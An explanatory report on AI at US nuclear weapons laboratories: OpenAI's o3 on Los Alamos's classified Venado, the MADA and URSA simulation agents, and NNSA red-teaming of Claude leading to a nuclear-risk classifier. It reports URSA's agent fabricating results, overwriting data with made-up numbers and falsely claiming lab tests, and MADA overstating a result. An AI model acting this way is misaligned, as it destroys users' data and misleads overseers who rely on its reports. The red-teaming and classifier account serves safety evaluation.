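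The move to the classified network cut off some research projects, according to Vox, and is a large part of why Los Alamos plans two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. In August 2025 the laboratory still expected a new machine for basic research in 2026. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build both machines with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) gives 2027 for Mission's full deployment and 2028 for Vision's.

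Researchers doing open science at Los Alamos will therefore have waited about three years for a successor to Venado. They still have Chicoma, a supercomputer reserved for such work, which ran most of the fracture project's simulations. They mainly lost the ability to train large models. The agreement with OpenAI is only partly responsible, because the laboratory had always planned to move Venado. But Chadwick's explanation suggests that the move happened earlier because of AI.

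### What changes when the laboratory holds the weights

A scientist types a question at a desktop computer, which sends it over the classified network to Venado. Venado computes the answer using its own copy of the model's weights, and OpenAI receives neither the question nor the answer. Scientists can therefore include classified material in a prompt, which DOE's 2024 guidance on commercial AI did not allow.

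The arrangement also removes OpenAI's usual means of preventing misuse. On its own servers, the company can scan conversations for signs of harm, suspend accounts or replace the model, but on Venado it can do none of this without the laboratory's help. Any refusals of dangerous requests that OpenAI trained into o3 do come with the weights. But weapons scientists have legitimate reasons to ask about plutonium and explosives, including some questions a public chatbot should decline, so a copy of o3 with all its public refusals might have been of limited use to them. The announcements do not address whether the installed copy refuses less.

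For OpenAI the main risk is theft. Anyone who copied the weights could run o3 on rented computers without paying OpenAI or being monitored by it. A weapons laboratory is better prepared for this than most customers, because the guards, clearances and isolated network that protect nuclear secrets also protect the weights. The remaining danger comes mostly from insiders. Venado's administrators can presumably read the weights. Their clearances show that the government trusts them with its secrets, but a clearance does not by itself create a duty to OpenAI. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI requires them to be licensed individually, as RSICC does for MCNP.

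The newest weights would be the most damaging to lose, which gives a company a reason to hand over a model late in its commercial life. But OpenAI didn't wait long to deliver o3, which it had released on 16 April 2025. If the delivery took place in May, the model was between two and seven weeks old.

Returning the file may be harder than delivering it, because storage that has been connected to a classified system normally has to stay under classified control. If Los Alamos also trained o3 further on weapons data, Zhang and Henderson's argument about weights would apply, and the new file might be Restricted Data. OpenAI could then own the rights to a model that most of its staff were not allowed to see.

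### What is known about the terms

The contract is not public, and most of what is known about its limits comes from one sentence in OpenAI's January announcement. The company promised to support the nuclear security work with "careful and selective review of use cases" and with AI safety advice from its researchers who hold security clearances. This implies that OpenAI has some say over what the laboratories do with the model, but it doesn't show whether the company can veto a project, whether it reviews single projects or broad categories, or whether anyone checks afterwards what users asked. An OpenAI researcher with a clearance could in principle read the logs at Los Alamos, but only if the laboratory agreed that the researcher needed to see them.

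The scope of the nuclear work is also vague. OpenAI described it as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide, which sounds more like arms control than weapons design. Gizmodo more bluntly titled its article *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game*. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, talked to Vox about using AI to find less sensitive high explosives and to make weapon components cheaper and safer to manufacture. Making an explosive harder to set off by accident is a safety measure, but it is also weapons development. Neither side has published the terms that determine whether o3 is allowed to help with it.

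The announcements also don't give the agreement's price or duration. They don't state whether the laboratory may fine-tune the model or is entitled to newer versions, who may handle the weights, or what happens to them when the agreement ends.

Microsoft's part is also unclear. In January 2025, OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft, its preferred partner for computing infrastructure, to deploy the model. But Venado is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with NVIDIA chips in a government building, so running the model there did not require Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft may have helped with the software that serves the model to many users at once. The August announcements thank NVIDIA and OpenAI at some length but do not mention Microsoft.

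### Whether 15,000 scientists have access

Several news reports in January 2025 gave the impression that the models would have a very large group of users. The Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI’s models for national security research* reported that up to 15,000 scientists would have access to Venado and the models on it. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* said OpenAI would provide its models to about 15,000 scientists.

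OpenAI's announcement used the number differently, saying that the national laboratories host approximately 15,000 scientists and that researchers from three laboratories would share Venado. The figure appears to cover the whole laboratory system, and most of those scientists have no reason to use a classified weapons network. A user needs a clearance, an account and probably a project that the laboratory considers suitable.

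How many people use the model is not public. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. For comparison, OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* counts 1,500 scientists from nine laboratories at a one-day event in February 2025, who entered more than 20,000 prompts, or about 13 each. That event was separate from Venado, and its attendance was only a tenth of 15,000.

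### Whether the chatbot has access to weapons secrets

Vox also reported that, because Venado is on a classified network, the chatbot "now has access" to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. The official announcements describe only a model that runs on a classified machine for national security research, and do not mention a connection to any archive.

Even when a language model runs on the same network as a document, it learns the contents only if someone pastes the text into a prompt, connects the model to a search tool that fetches it, or trains the model on it.

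Users can almost certainly paste in classified text, since that is the main advantage of running the model on a classified machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) also describes Terrier, a chatbot on the classified network that searches more than two million documents, many of them about old weapons work. Terrier finds passages relevant to a question and returns results from the documents themselves, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Its developers had to ensure that each user had both the clearance and the "need-to-know" for a file, meaning that the user's job requires that particular secret. The magazine does not name the language models behind Terrier, so it is unclear whether o3 is one of them.

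There is less evidence that anyone has trained o3 on weapons data. Vox reports that information from more than 1,000 nuclear tests is now training data for AI models, but does not specify which ones. Los Alamos trains many of its own models, and Vox could easily be referring to those. The need-to-know rule also gives the laboratory a good reason not to train a shared chatbot on everything. Terrier can check a user's permissions before it opens a file, but a model trained on all the files could not reliably keep what it learned from one of them out of its answers to someone who isn't allowed to read that file.

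Keating's visit is also evidence against the broad version of the claim. Grider showed him a robotic library of magnetic tapes and told him it held the world's nuclear information. The laboratory keeps those data on tape instead of on an accessible network because they are so sensitive. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that cleared scientists may now show the model classified information and some probably do, which is still a large change from 2024.

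### How old the model is

In August 2025, 134 days after o3's public release, the laboratory announced that the model was running on Venado. GPT-5 had replaced o3 as OpenAI's best model earlier that month, but the difference was small. On the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark results, o3 scores 147.1 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. The classified machine was therefore running a model close to the best available.

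Scientists probably waited less than 134 days. The weights arrived in May, and Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in its spring 2026 magazine that OpenAI's models had begun running on Venado "about a year ago". If so, the first users got the model within weeks of its public release.

The larger problem is the gap that has opened since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the same index, about 20 points above o3, which was almost 18 months old by early October.

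It is unclear whether Los Alamos still uses o3 on Venado. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published in July, mentions "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming any. OpenAI offers newer tools to other laboratory researchers under a separate programme. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos seems to have announced a successor to o3 on Venado, though they may have installed one, since a laboratory doesn't have to disclose what runs on its classified machines. If they haven't, researchers working on unclassified problems can now use a much better model than weapons designers can.

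An old model on Venado can still summarise a report or explain a subroutine. It falls further behind on long tasks in which an agent has to plan, run programs and correct itself, where newer models have improved most. However, a fixed model makes results easier to reproduce, because its weights stay the same until the laboratory changes them.

### What scientists use it for

Public accounts of the model's use come mostly from managers and contain few details. Vox reported that users type questions on their desktop computers much as they would with the public ChatGPT, but its reporter was not allowed to try it. Grider was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model. He hopes AI will let the laboratory "get out of the code business". This fits with the interest in having models read and translate the old weapons codes.

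Several of the article's examples involve other kinds of AI or ordinary simulation. Grider described giving a simulated weapon a defect and then blowing it up a thousand different ways. Venado's simulation codes do that work, and a chatbot could at most help set up the runs or interpret them. Alex Scheinker, a physicist, uses AI to operate the laboratory's particle accelerator, and chemists use it to design radiation treatments for cancer. As far as the article shows, neither example involves o3. Researchers also said they increasingly use AI to propose new compounds and materials for testing, which is closer to what a reasoning model is good at.

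Teresa Robbins, the NNSA's acting administrator in 2025, listed analyzing diagnostic data, designing experiments and running facilities as current uses of AI on the agency's computers. She was describing the agency's AI work in general. Los Alamos does not seem to have published any measurement of o3's contribution, such as how often its suggestions proved right or how much time it saved. Much of the relevant work is classified, so the lack of published results does not mean that the model is useless. But the laboratory could presumably report an error rate on unclassified test problems without revealing anything sensitive. Until it does, outsiders must judge the model mainly by the enthusiasm of the people in charge.

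### Errors and dependence on one company

Critics worry most about mistakes. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, on the web forum LessWrong, drew attention to Keating's article. One reader then complained that o3 would bluff about almost anything and hoped that the laboratory had used it only for tasks whose results could be checked. Another thought o3 was unlikely to be powerful enough to do something catastrophic on its own.

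The worry about bluffing seems well founded where a model's answers can't be tested. A scientist can check a routine translated from Fortran into C++ by running both versions and comparing the results. But if a model gives a plausible but wrong reason for an odd result in a 1970s underground test, nobody can repeat the test to find out. Newer models can also make mistakes without any warning, as GPT-5.4 did with its tallies in Ji and Boriskina's tests.

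Ziomek makes a broader objection in *Letter to the Editor*, published on the website of Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore. She argues that faster work is not always better at a nuclear weapons laboratory, where safety depends on careful human judgement, and that an AI system may miss failing equipment in an ageing building. She was writing about Livermore and a newer DOE programme, but her point applies to the NNSA's plans more widely because Robbins's list includes running facilities.

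The replies from Los Alamos mostly address a different fear, that AI will turn on humanity. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, told Vox that the laboratory was not building Skynet, the computer network that does so in the *Terminator* films. Scheinker called AI "just more math". These remarks do little to reassure someone who worries about a confident wrong answer. Earl Lawrence, now chief scientist of the National Security AI Office, has been more cautious, acknowledging in a magazine article by the laboratory that the technology has "scary parts".

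A stronger reply is that the laboratories already compare their simulations with old tests and new experiments, and certify the stockpile each year. A bad suggestion from o3 would have to get past all these checks to affect a warhead. This is reassuring as long as the reviewers know enough to catch the error and have time to look. Lawrence himself raised the concern that junior scientists have traditionally learned their craft through the routine work that AI is now taking over, and he thinks the laboratory will have to be deliberate about how it trains them.

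Managers acknowledge that they depend on industry. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale, the laboratory was not leading. Brandon Williams, the NNSA administrator, said in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that the government can no longer set the pace or the terms in AI, and that a procurement cycle of five to seven years would leave it far behind. He favours the cloud because it lets the agency keep up with industry's improvements. At about the same time, the NNSA announced that it had approved a cloud for classified weapons data.

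Los Alamos depends on OpenAI for upgrades but not for daily work. If OpenAI and the government had a dispute, the copy of the model on Venado would keep running. But the laboratory would need OpenAI's consent to get a better model, and by then its scientists may have built their tools and habits around OpenAI's. An open-weight model would remove the need for consent, and running a second supplier's model alongside OpenAI's would give the laboratory a fallback. Los Alamos has not disclosed whether Venado runs any model besides OpenAI's.

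## AI agents that run fusion simulations at Livermore and Los Alamos

On Venado, scientists mostly type questions to a language model and read its answers. Livermore and Los Alamos have also built agents that set up simulations, run them and choose what to simulate next. Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025) introduced Livermore's system, MADA, in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*. Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) gave it more tools and larger tests in *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*. Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025) released Los Alamos's system, the Universal Research and Scientific Agent, as open-source software in *URSA*. Both laboratories tested their agents on unclassified problems from inertial confinement fusion and published the numbers, so outsiders can judge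 these systems much better than o3's work on Venado.

### How a language model operates a simulation code

A language model produces text, so it needs another program to start a simulation. That program gives the model a list of functions, each with a name and a description of its inputs. When the model writes a request for a function in the right format, the program runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and the agent repeats this cycle until it finishes the task or somebody stops it.

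MADA sends its requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. Each piece of software gets its own MCP server, a small program that checks the inputs, runs the software and returns a result or an error message. Livermore's server for Flux, which allocates the supercomputer's processors to jobs, can submit one job or many and check on their progress. The server for MARBL, the multiphysics code, can prepare a set of runs, rank the results and draw two kinds of plot.

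This arrangement lets a model use MARBL without reading its source code, just as an agent could run MCNP from the executable alone. The model has access only to the function descriptions, the numbers it sends and the results it gets back. For a warhead simulation, though, keeping the code in the building would not be enough, because the results are also secret and would reach whatever computer runs the model.

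Menon and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4 and ran the simulations on Tuolumne, a Livermore supercomputer with 1,152 nodes. They do not say where the language models ran. OpenAI has not published the weights of either model, so Livermore must have reached them over a network or held its own copy, as Los Alamos does on Venado. A network connection seems more likely for unclassified work. Shachar and colleagues mention "frontier reasoning models" without naming the one they used. Grosskopf and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 and o3 and two smaller models, but do not say where they were hosted.

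### One round of capsule design

The October 2025 version of MADA designed a capsule like those at the National Ignition Facility. The outer layer of such a capsule, the ablator, blows off when X-rays heat it, and this drives the rest inwards. Inside it is a shell of frozen deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, and inside that is a gas of the same fuel. MADA could change five dimensions: the radius of the gas, the thickness of the ice and the thicknesses of three ablator layers. Combining the two papers, a full round of design works as follows:

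1. **Request.** The user describes the goal in ordinary English. In one example, the user asked for 20 varied capsules and told the agent to list them and wait for confirmation. A planning agent divides the request among the other agents.
2. **Mesh.** In the 2026 version, a geometry agent builds the mesh by writing commands for Cubit, a program from Sandia, or PMesh, from Livermore. It first searches the manuals for relevant commands. For Cubit it also receives a text list of every corner, edge and surface, because models that look at pictures of a shape often miss details. The 2025 version had a simulation agent that edited MARBL's input file.
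3. **Job submission.** A job management agent sends the runs to Flux and monitors them. It can diagnose and restart runs that fail.
4. **Simulation.** MARBL calculates the implosion in the usual way, without any help from the language model.
5. **Emulator training.** An inverse design agent can have the results used to train an emulator, a fast statistical model that stands in for the slow simulation.
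6. **Reading the plots.** The emulator draws plots for new capsules, and the language model looks at them as images.
7. **Next design.** The inverse design agent compares the capsules and proposes another batch.

The emulator, called Professor, is a neural network with 100 million parameters. Each training example pairs a capsule's five dimensions with pictures from its simulation, such as a plot of density against radius and time. Professor learns to generate these pictures for capsules that nobody has simulated. During training, a second network learns to distinguish Professor's pictures from real simulation results, and this feedback improves Professor's output. Training typically takes about 3,000 simulations and then an hour on four AMD processors.

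The most important plot shows the fuel's average temperature against its areal density. Areal density is density multiplied by radius, and it measures how much fuel the particles from a fusion reaction must cross before they escape. Above a line on the plot called the Meldner curve, the fuel heats itself and burns in a runaway reaction. The agent has to determine whether a capsule's path crosses that line.

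In the first batch, 1 of 20 capsules crossed it. The agent then tried small variations on that capsule and some more distant designs, and 15 of the next 20 crossed it. By the ninth and last batch, all 20 did. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a more traditional optimiser would also have succeeded. They value the agent mainly because it can explain its choices and a user can change the goal in conversation.

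The comparison with the first batch probably overstates the improvement. The nine batches of 20 total 180 capsules, but the emulator that evaluated them had already needed about 3,000 simulations. If those simulations covered the same range of dimensions, some of the simulated capsules presumably burned too, and the best of them would be a fairer baseline. The paper does not report that baseline or a full MARBL run to confirm the agent's final choice.

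The tables in the paper's appendix also contain mistakes that the agent did not flag. The agent described its first batch as a Latin hypercube sample, which divides each dimension's range into 20 equal intervals and uses every interval once. But two of the capsules have gas radii of 210 and 216 micrometres, which fall in the same interval, and all five dimensions increase together in the first ten capsules, whereas a proper sample would have shuffled them. The agent's final choice of best design has an areal density of 0.21 grams per square centimetre, but a capsule with the same dimensions is listed in the last batch at 0.18. The model was reading values off a plot, so this may be a reading error. But the whole last batch lies between 0.17 and 0.20, so errors of that size would make the agent's ranking of those capsules meaningless.

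### The two instabilities in the 2026 tests

A capsule that burns in a simple simulation can fail in reality because its layers mix. Menon and colleagues therefore tested MADA on two instabilities that cause mixing.

The Rayleigh–Taylor instability occurs when a light fluid pushes a heavier one. It empties an upturned glass of water. Air pressure could hold the water up, but ripples grow on the surface and let the air in. In a capsule, thin hot material pushes the dense shell inwards, and near the end the hot gas in the centre slows the shell down. Ripples can grow at both stages and carry cold material into the hot fuel.

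While a ripple is small, its height after time *t* is

η(t) = η₀ cosh(γt), where γ = √(Agk).

Here η₀ is the ripple's starting height, *g* is the acceleration and *k* is 2π divided by the ripple's wavelength. *A*, the Atwood number, is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a ripple 1 micrometre high, a wavelength of 100 micrometres, an Atwood number of 0.5 and an acceleration of 82 micrometres per nanosecond squared. The growth rate γ is then about 1.6 per nanosecond, so after 1 nanosecond the ripple is 2.6 micrometres high.

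After 3.3 nanoseconds the same formula gives a height of 100 micrometres, equal to the ripple's wavelength, but it stops being valid well before then. One simple correction assumes that once the ripple's height reaches a tenth of its wavelength, here 10 micrometres, it keeps growing at the speed it has at that point. It reaches that height after 1.86 nanoseconds, when it is growing at 16 micrometres per nanosecond. The corrected height at 3.3 nanoseconds is therefore about 33 micrometres, a third of the uncorrected value.

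The Richtmyer–Meshkov instability starts when a shock wave crosses a rippled boundary. Pressure and density then change in different directions along the ripple, which makes the material swirl and the ripple grow into a jet. Because the shock gives one sudden push instead of a steady one, the ripple at first grows at a roughly constant speed, not exponentially.

### What the agents found, and against which baseline

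The table gives MADA's results and the main result for URSA. In the first three rows a lower score is better.

| Problem | Language model | What evaluated the designs | Designs tried | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richtmyer–Meshkov, metal and plastic (MADA) | o3 | Laghos | 40 | Score of 3.7 | 4.1 for the starting design |
| Richtmyer–Meshkov, copper impact (MADA) | o3 | Emulator trained on 1,024 MARBL runs | Under 40 in each of five searches | Lowest known score, 9, every time | 100 gradient-based searches, many of which got stuck |
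| Rayleigh–Taylor (MADA) | GPT-5.4 | MARBL | About 1,800 | Score of 0.0179 | 0.0244, the best of the first 200 |
| Fusion capsule (MADA) | Not named | Emulator trained on about 3,000 MARBL runs | 20 in each of nine batches | 20 of 20 burned in the last batch | 1 of 20 in the first |
| Double-shell fusion target (URSA) | o1 or o3, with a smaller model | Helios | Fewer than 10 | Near-optimal yield, over 10<sup>17</sup> neutrons | 47 and about 65 runs for Bayesian optimisation |

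In the metal and plastic problem, the agent could change how energy was distributed in the metal, which determines the shocks that reach the boundary. Laghos, a small open-source relative of MARBL, simulated the result. The score was 15 times the square of the boundary's distortion, plus 4 divided by (1 + its speed). Lower was better, so a good design moved the boundary fast and kept it flat. A flat boundary that did not move would score 4.0. The starting design scored slightly worse than that, and the best design slightly better. Menon and colleagues correctly call this a 10% improvement, but the figure doesn't indicate much about the physics.

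The time saved is more impressive. The agent ran two batches of 20 simulations in about 40 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for Laghos to run. The Livermore team estimates that a comparable study usually takes a person days, because someone has to write the scripts, watch the jobs and extract the numbers. The team did not time anyone doing this, but the estimate is believable.

In the copper problem, one copper plate strikes another, and the agent chose the shape of the surface where the instability grows. A gradient-based search improves step by step from a random start, so it can get stuck on an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall. When the goal was to make the instability as weak as possible, all five of MADA's searches avoided this. But the best answer is a flat surface, which has no ripple to grow, and a model trained on physics textbooks could have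 given that answer without a search. When the goal was to make the instability as strong as possible, the agent missed the best answer, which some of the gradient-based searches found, but still called its own result the "global champion".

The Rayleigh–Taylor problem is the best evidence that an agent can do more than run scripts. The score measured how thoroughly the two fluids had mixed, from 0 for completely separate to 1 for evenly mixed throughout. The agent could vary eight continuous quantities, such as the densities and the acceleration, and two whole numbers that set the ripple's pattern. After 200 runs, the two best designs had different patterns. The agent proposed two small studies to test whether each design would do better with the other's pattern, and two larger ones that kept the original patterns. One of the swaps produced the best design of all in only 60 runs, while 1,000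 runs around the original leader reached only 0.0202.

Menon and colleagues argue that refining the best early design alone would have missed this combination. That is probably true, but a standard optimiser that treated the pattern as two more variables might also have tried it. They did not test such an optimiser with the same number of runs (1,800), so it is unclear how much the agent's reasoning contributed.

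In early trials, fully autonomous agents wasted computing time on badly planned runs, so the team required a person to approve each follow-up study. The team also found that agents made fewer errors when each tool did one narrow job, and that stating limits such as valid parameter ranges in the prompt worked better than relying on the model's general knowledge.

### How URSA differs from MADA

MADA has a separate agent for each stage of a simulation study. URSA's agents are divided by type of research work, and the same agents can be used for fusion, materials or statistics. Its planning agent writes a list of steps, which a second call to the language model criticises until it approves them. A research agent searches the web and summarises what it finds. An execution agent writes programs and runs commands. For harder design problems, a hypothesizer agent stages a debate in which one role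 proposes a solution, another looks for flaws and a third argues as a competitor.

The main practical difference is that MADA's agents mostly call functions that Livermore's engineers wrote in advance, whereas URSA's execution agent is free to write any program for the task. URSA is therefore easier to use on a new problem but can go wrong in more ways.

Grosskopf and colleagues tested URSA on a double-shell target, in which an outer shell collapses onto an inner one that holds the fuel. The agent chose the dimensions of five layers, and Helios, a radiation-hydrodynamics code, calculated how many neutrons the fusion reactions would produce. URSA found near-optimal designs in fewer than 10 runs. Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next design, needed 47 runs in the best of four attempts that started from 10 random designs. The paper gives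 a total of 65 runs for an attempt that started from 50, but the 50 initial runs and 18 further ones it describes add up to 68.

URSA's prompt included the full text of a published article on double-shell design and a statement that a yield above 10<sup>17</sup> should be possible, while the optimiser started with no information about fusion. The test is therefore good evidence that reading the literature reduces the number of simulations needed, which matters when each run takes hours or days. It is only weak evidence that a language model searches better than an optimiser with the same information, especially as there were only three URSA searches.

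The paper includes an appendix on failures. During development, the connection to Helios was faulty. The execution agent once noted that it could not run the code, but still wrote a report with an invented optimal design and a plausible graph of its progress. In another test, it ran into an error with a data file and replaced the file with made-up numbers in the correct format. The original data survived only because someone had a backup. When asked to find new alloys, URSA reported that it had made and tested them in a laboratory, and kept doing so after being told several times that it could not.

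The execution agent's published instructions forbid placeholder data, though it is unclear whether the team added that rule before or after these incidents. URSA also uses a language model to check whether each command is safe before running it. But that model is instructed to assume that running Python is safe because the files come from a trusted source, even though the agent writes many of those files itself. The check would probably approve a script that overwrites someone's data. Grosskopf and colleagues recommend running such agents in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, which would matter even more near secret data.

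### From a simulated score to a real capsule

All of these problems have a score that a computer can calculate in minutes. The agents are good at them because they can try something, check the score and try again. A fusion experiment rarely has such a clear goal. Shachar and colleagues point out that the capsule with the highest calculated energy may fail if its dimensions are slightly off, so human designers usually weigh several goals at once.

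The simulations also leave out much of what makes capsules fail. Helios is a one-dimensional code that models the target as a perfect sphere, so it cannot simulate how ripples grow. The images from MADA's capsule emulator have only radius and time as axes, so they would not show ripples around the shell either. In both cases, the agent could choose a capsule that the Rayleigh–Taylor instability would tear apart.

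Neither laboratory has reported building a target that these agents designed. According to Shachar and colleagues, a team would first have to calibrate the simulations against experimental data, work out the uncertainties and allow for the ways in which the code differs from reality. There are no published results for classified problems, though the weapons laboratories presumably hope to use something like MADA on them, since the NNSA's simulation programme helped pay for it. But an agent that does well on two simple fluids may do much worse on a code with decades of special cases, when experts disagree about how to score the results.

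### Code, data, computers or experts

The physics of fusion capsules is dual-use, with both civilian and weapons applications. An instruction to reduce the mixing of two fluids could come from a fusion company, a university or a weapons programme, and the agent would run the same loop for each. Whether these agents make proliferation easier depends on which necessary input is hardest to get.

The agent software is the easiest part to obtain. Los Alamos released URSA for free, and *FermiLink* (2026) describes a similar system that supports many simulation packages and works with commercial coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google or with open-weight models. Livermore has been more cautious and published no software or data with its first MADA paper. This prevents outsiders from checking the results but probably does little to stop them from building an equivalent.

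Computing power is a relatively weak barrier, at least for problems of this size. The supercomputer Tuolumne has 4,608 accelerators, and training the capsule emulator takes an hour on just four of them. The Rayleigh–Taylor simulations took 10–15 minutes each, so running all 1,800 one after another on the same share of the machine would take 300–450 hours. A well-funded company or a government could rent or buy enough hardware for this. Detailed three-dimensional simulations of a whole implosion need far more hardware.

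Codes are harder to assess. Laghos is open source, and anyone can write a basic program for the same equations. But Livermore still controls MARBL and HYDRA, which include much more physics, and an agent cannot use a code that its user doesn't have. A coding agent might help write a replacement, but validating it would take experiments, as it would for any rival to MCNP.

This makes experimental data the scarcest of these inputs. Radha and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos and NVIDIA, stress that fusion experiments are expensive and infrequent, and that researchers tend to publish successes and leave failures in poorly organised records. An emulator does not solve this problem, because it learns only the assumptions already built into the simulation code. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about neutron stars, where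 large simulated training sets add no independent observations. For nuclear weapons, the gap between those who have test data and those who don't is even wider.

Published knowledge is already in the models. Radha and colleagues wrote 250 questions on fusion physics and gave them to 22 language models. When GPT-5.4 could search the literature, its score rose from 63.2 to at most 64.5 out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The Los Alamos team also trained an open-weight model further on 1.3 million scientific documents and many worked questions. Its score rose by 10.7 points to about 40, far below the 69.2 scored by Claude Sonnet 5, the best model in the test. A laboratory that has only open literature to add would do better to start with a stronger model.

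The same test suggests that experts are still necessary. Language-model judges found critical errors in 58–71% of the answers to numerical questions, depending on the model that answered. An agent that can run code should make fewer arithmetic errors, and newer models would probably do better too, but some of the mistakes were about physics. When the Los Alamos team set the ripple problem described above, none of the four best models gave a correct height at 3.3 nanoseconds. Two of the answers included a warning that the simple formula no longer applied, and the other two used it without comment. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got the right answer after a physicist who already knew that growth changes from one form to another rewrote the question to explain this.

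Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations*, found something similar when URSA ran LAMMPS, an open code that simulates atoms. From a one-sentence request, the agent correctly calculated several properties of aluminium, but it gave the melting point as 868 ± 5 kelvin, while the reference calculation gave 934 ± 20. A longer prompt that spelled out the expert's method produced 947–950 kelvin, which agrees with the reference. As with the wrong tallies in Ji and Boriskina's tests, nothing in the first run indicated a mistake, and the small margin of error made the result look precise.

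Agents seem to reduce the hours of expert work more than the need for an expert. This would help a weapons programme with a few good physicists and too little time, since each physicist could supervise many more simulations. It would help an amateur group much less, because the group could produce thousands of results without knowing which were wrong. If this is right, keeping test data and validated codes secret still provides real protection, but less against governments that already have some expertise.

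That protection could also weaken because, once an expert has written a good prompt or an MCP server, other people can use it without understanding everything in it. Somasundaram and colleagues print their detailed melting-point prompt in an appendix, so the next user only has to copy it. Publishing the prompt is good scientific practice for aluminium, but the prompts and tool servers for a restricted code could come to contain much of what a designer knows, and the laboratories may need to control them as carefully as they now control the input files.

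## Government nuclear experts testing Claude, and the classifier that came of it

Scientists at the weapons laboratories want AI models with as much knowledge of physics as possible, but the NNSA also has to worry about what other people could learn from them. In April 2024 its experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic later used what the experts learned to build a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, to look for signs of weapons work in conversations with Claude. Here the government was supplying knowledge to a company, rather than receiving a model from one as it did on Venado, and it had to decide how much Anthropic's staff could see.

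### Why Anthropic could not test Claude alone

Testing a model's knowledge requires knowing the right answers. For nuclear weapon design, those answers are Restricted Data, which people who hold it may not share with anyone who lacks a clearance. An uncleared Anthropic employee who asked Claude for the dimensions of a weapon component could not tell whether the reply was accurate or merely plausible. Anthropic says only that the sensitivity of the information makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

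Hiring people with clearances would solve only part of the problem. They could judge Claude's answers but could not explain their judgments to uncleared colleagues, who presumably do most of the model's training and filtering. Even reporting that Claude answered a particular question correctly could reveal a secret, because anyone with access to Claude could then learn the answer by asking it the same question. The company could not safely write its own answer key from public sources either, because under the "born secret" doctrine a correct key might itself be Restricted Data.

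Biology is easier in this respect because most of what virologists know is unclassified. A company can pay them to write questions and grade the answers, and it can publish the score.

### From secret tests to a list Anthropic could read

The NNSA's experts were red teaming the model, or trying to make it do harm or reveal what it should not. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet first and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. According to Axios, Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. The testers worked in a top secret environment, where they could presumably include classified details in their questions and check the replies for accuracy. They had been testing for about six months when President Biden issued a memorandum calling on DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

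The pilot programme was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic told Axios that it would share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, but it did not publish the findings. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the testers ever got information from Claude that would help someone build a nuclear bomb.

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began working on protections. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a nuclear weapon and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It was able to write the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read, because recognising a worrying question takes less secret knowledge than answering it.

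Even such a list reveals which topics weapons experts consider important. More detailed indicators would probably improve the classifier, but they would also reveal more to the people who build it and to anyone who stole the list. Anthropic's announcement gives no examples of the indicators, so outsiders cannot judge how the NNSA weighed accuracy against secrecy.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, which the company compares to a spam filter. To test it, they needed conversations already labelled as harmful or harmless. Anthropic did not want to give its users' conversations to the government, and the NNSA could not share classified material, so the two agreed to use synthetic prompts. The NNSA supplied some examples, from which Anthropic generated hundreds more. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total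 at more than 300.

Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the classifier's labels matched the expected ones. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. The company says overcoming the differences between a security agency and a private firm was harder than the technical work.

### What 96% accuracy means

In the preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and did not flag any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

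Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but the three figures are enough to work out the proportions. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. They made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. If *h* is the harmful share of the test set, then

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones. The classifier missed 11 of the harmful prompts.

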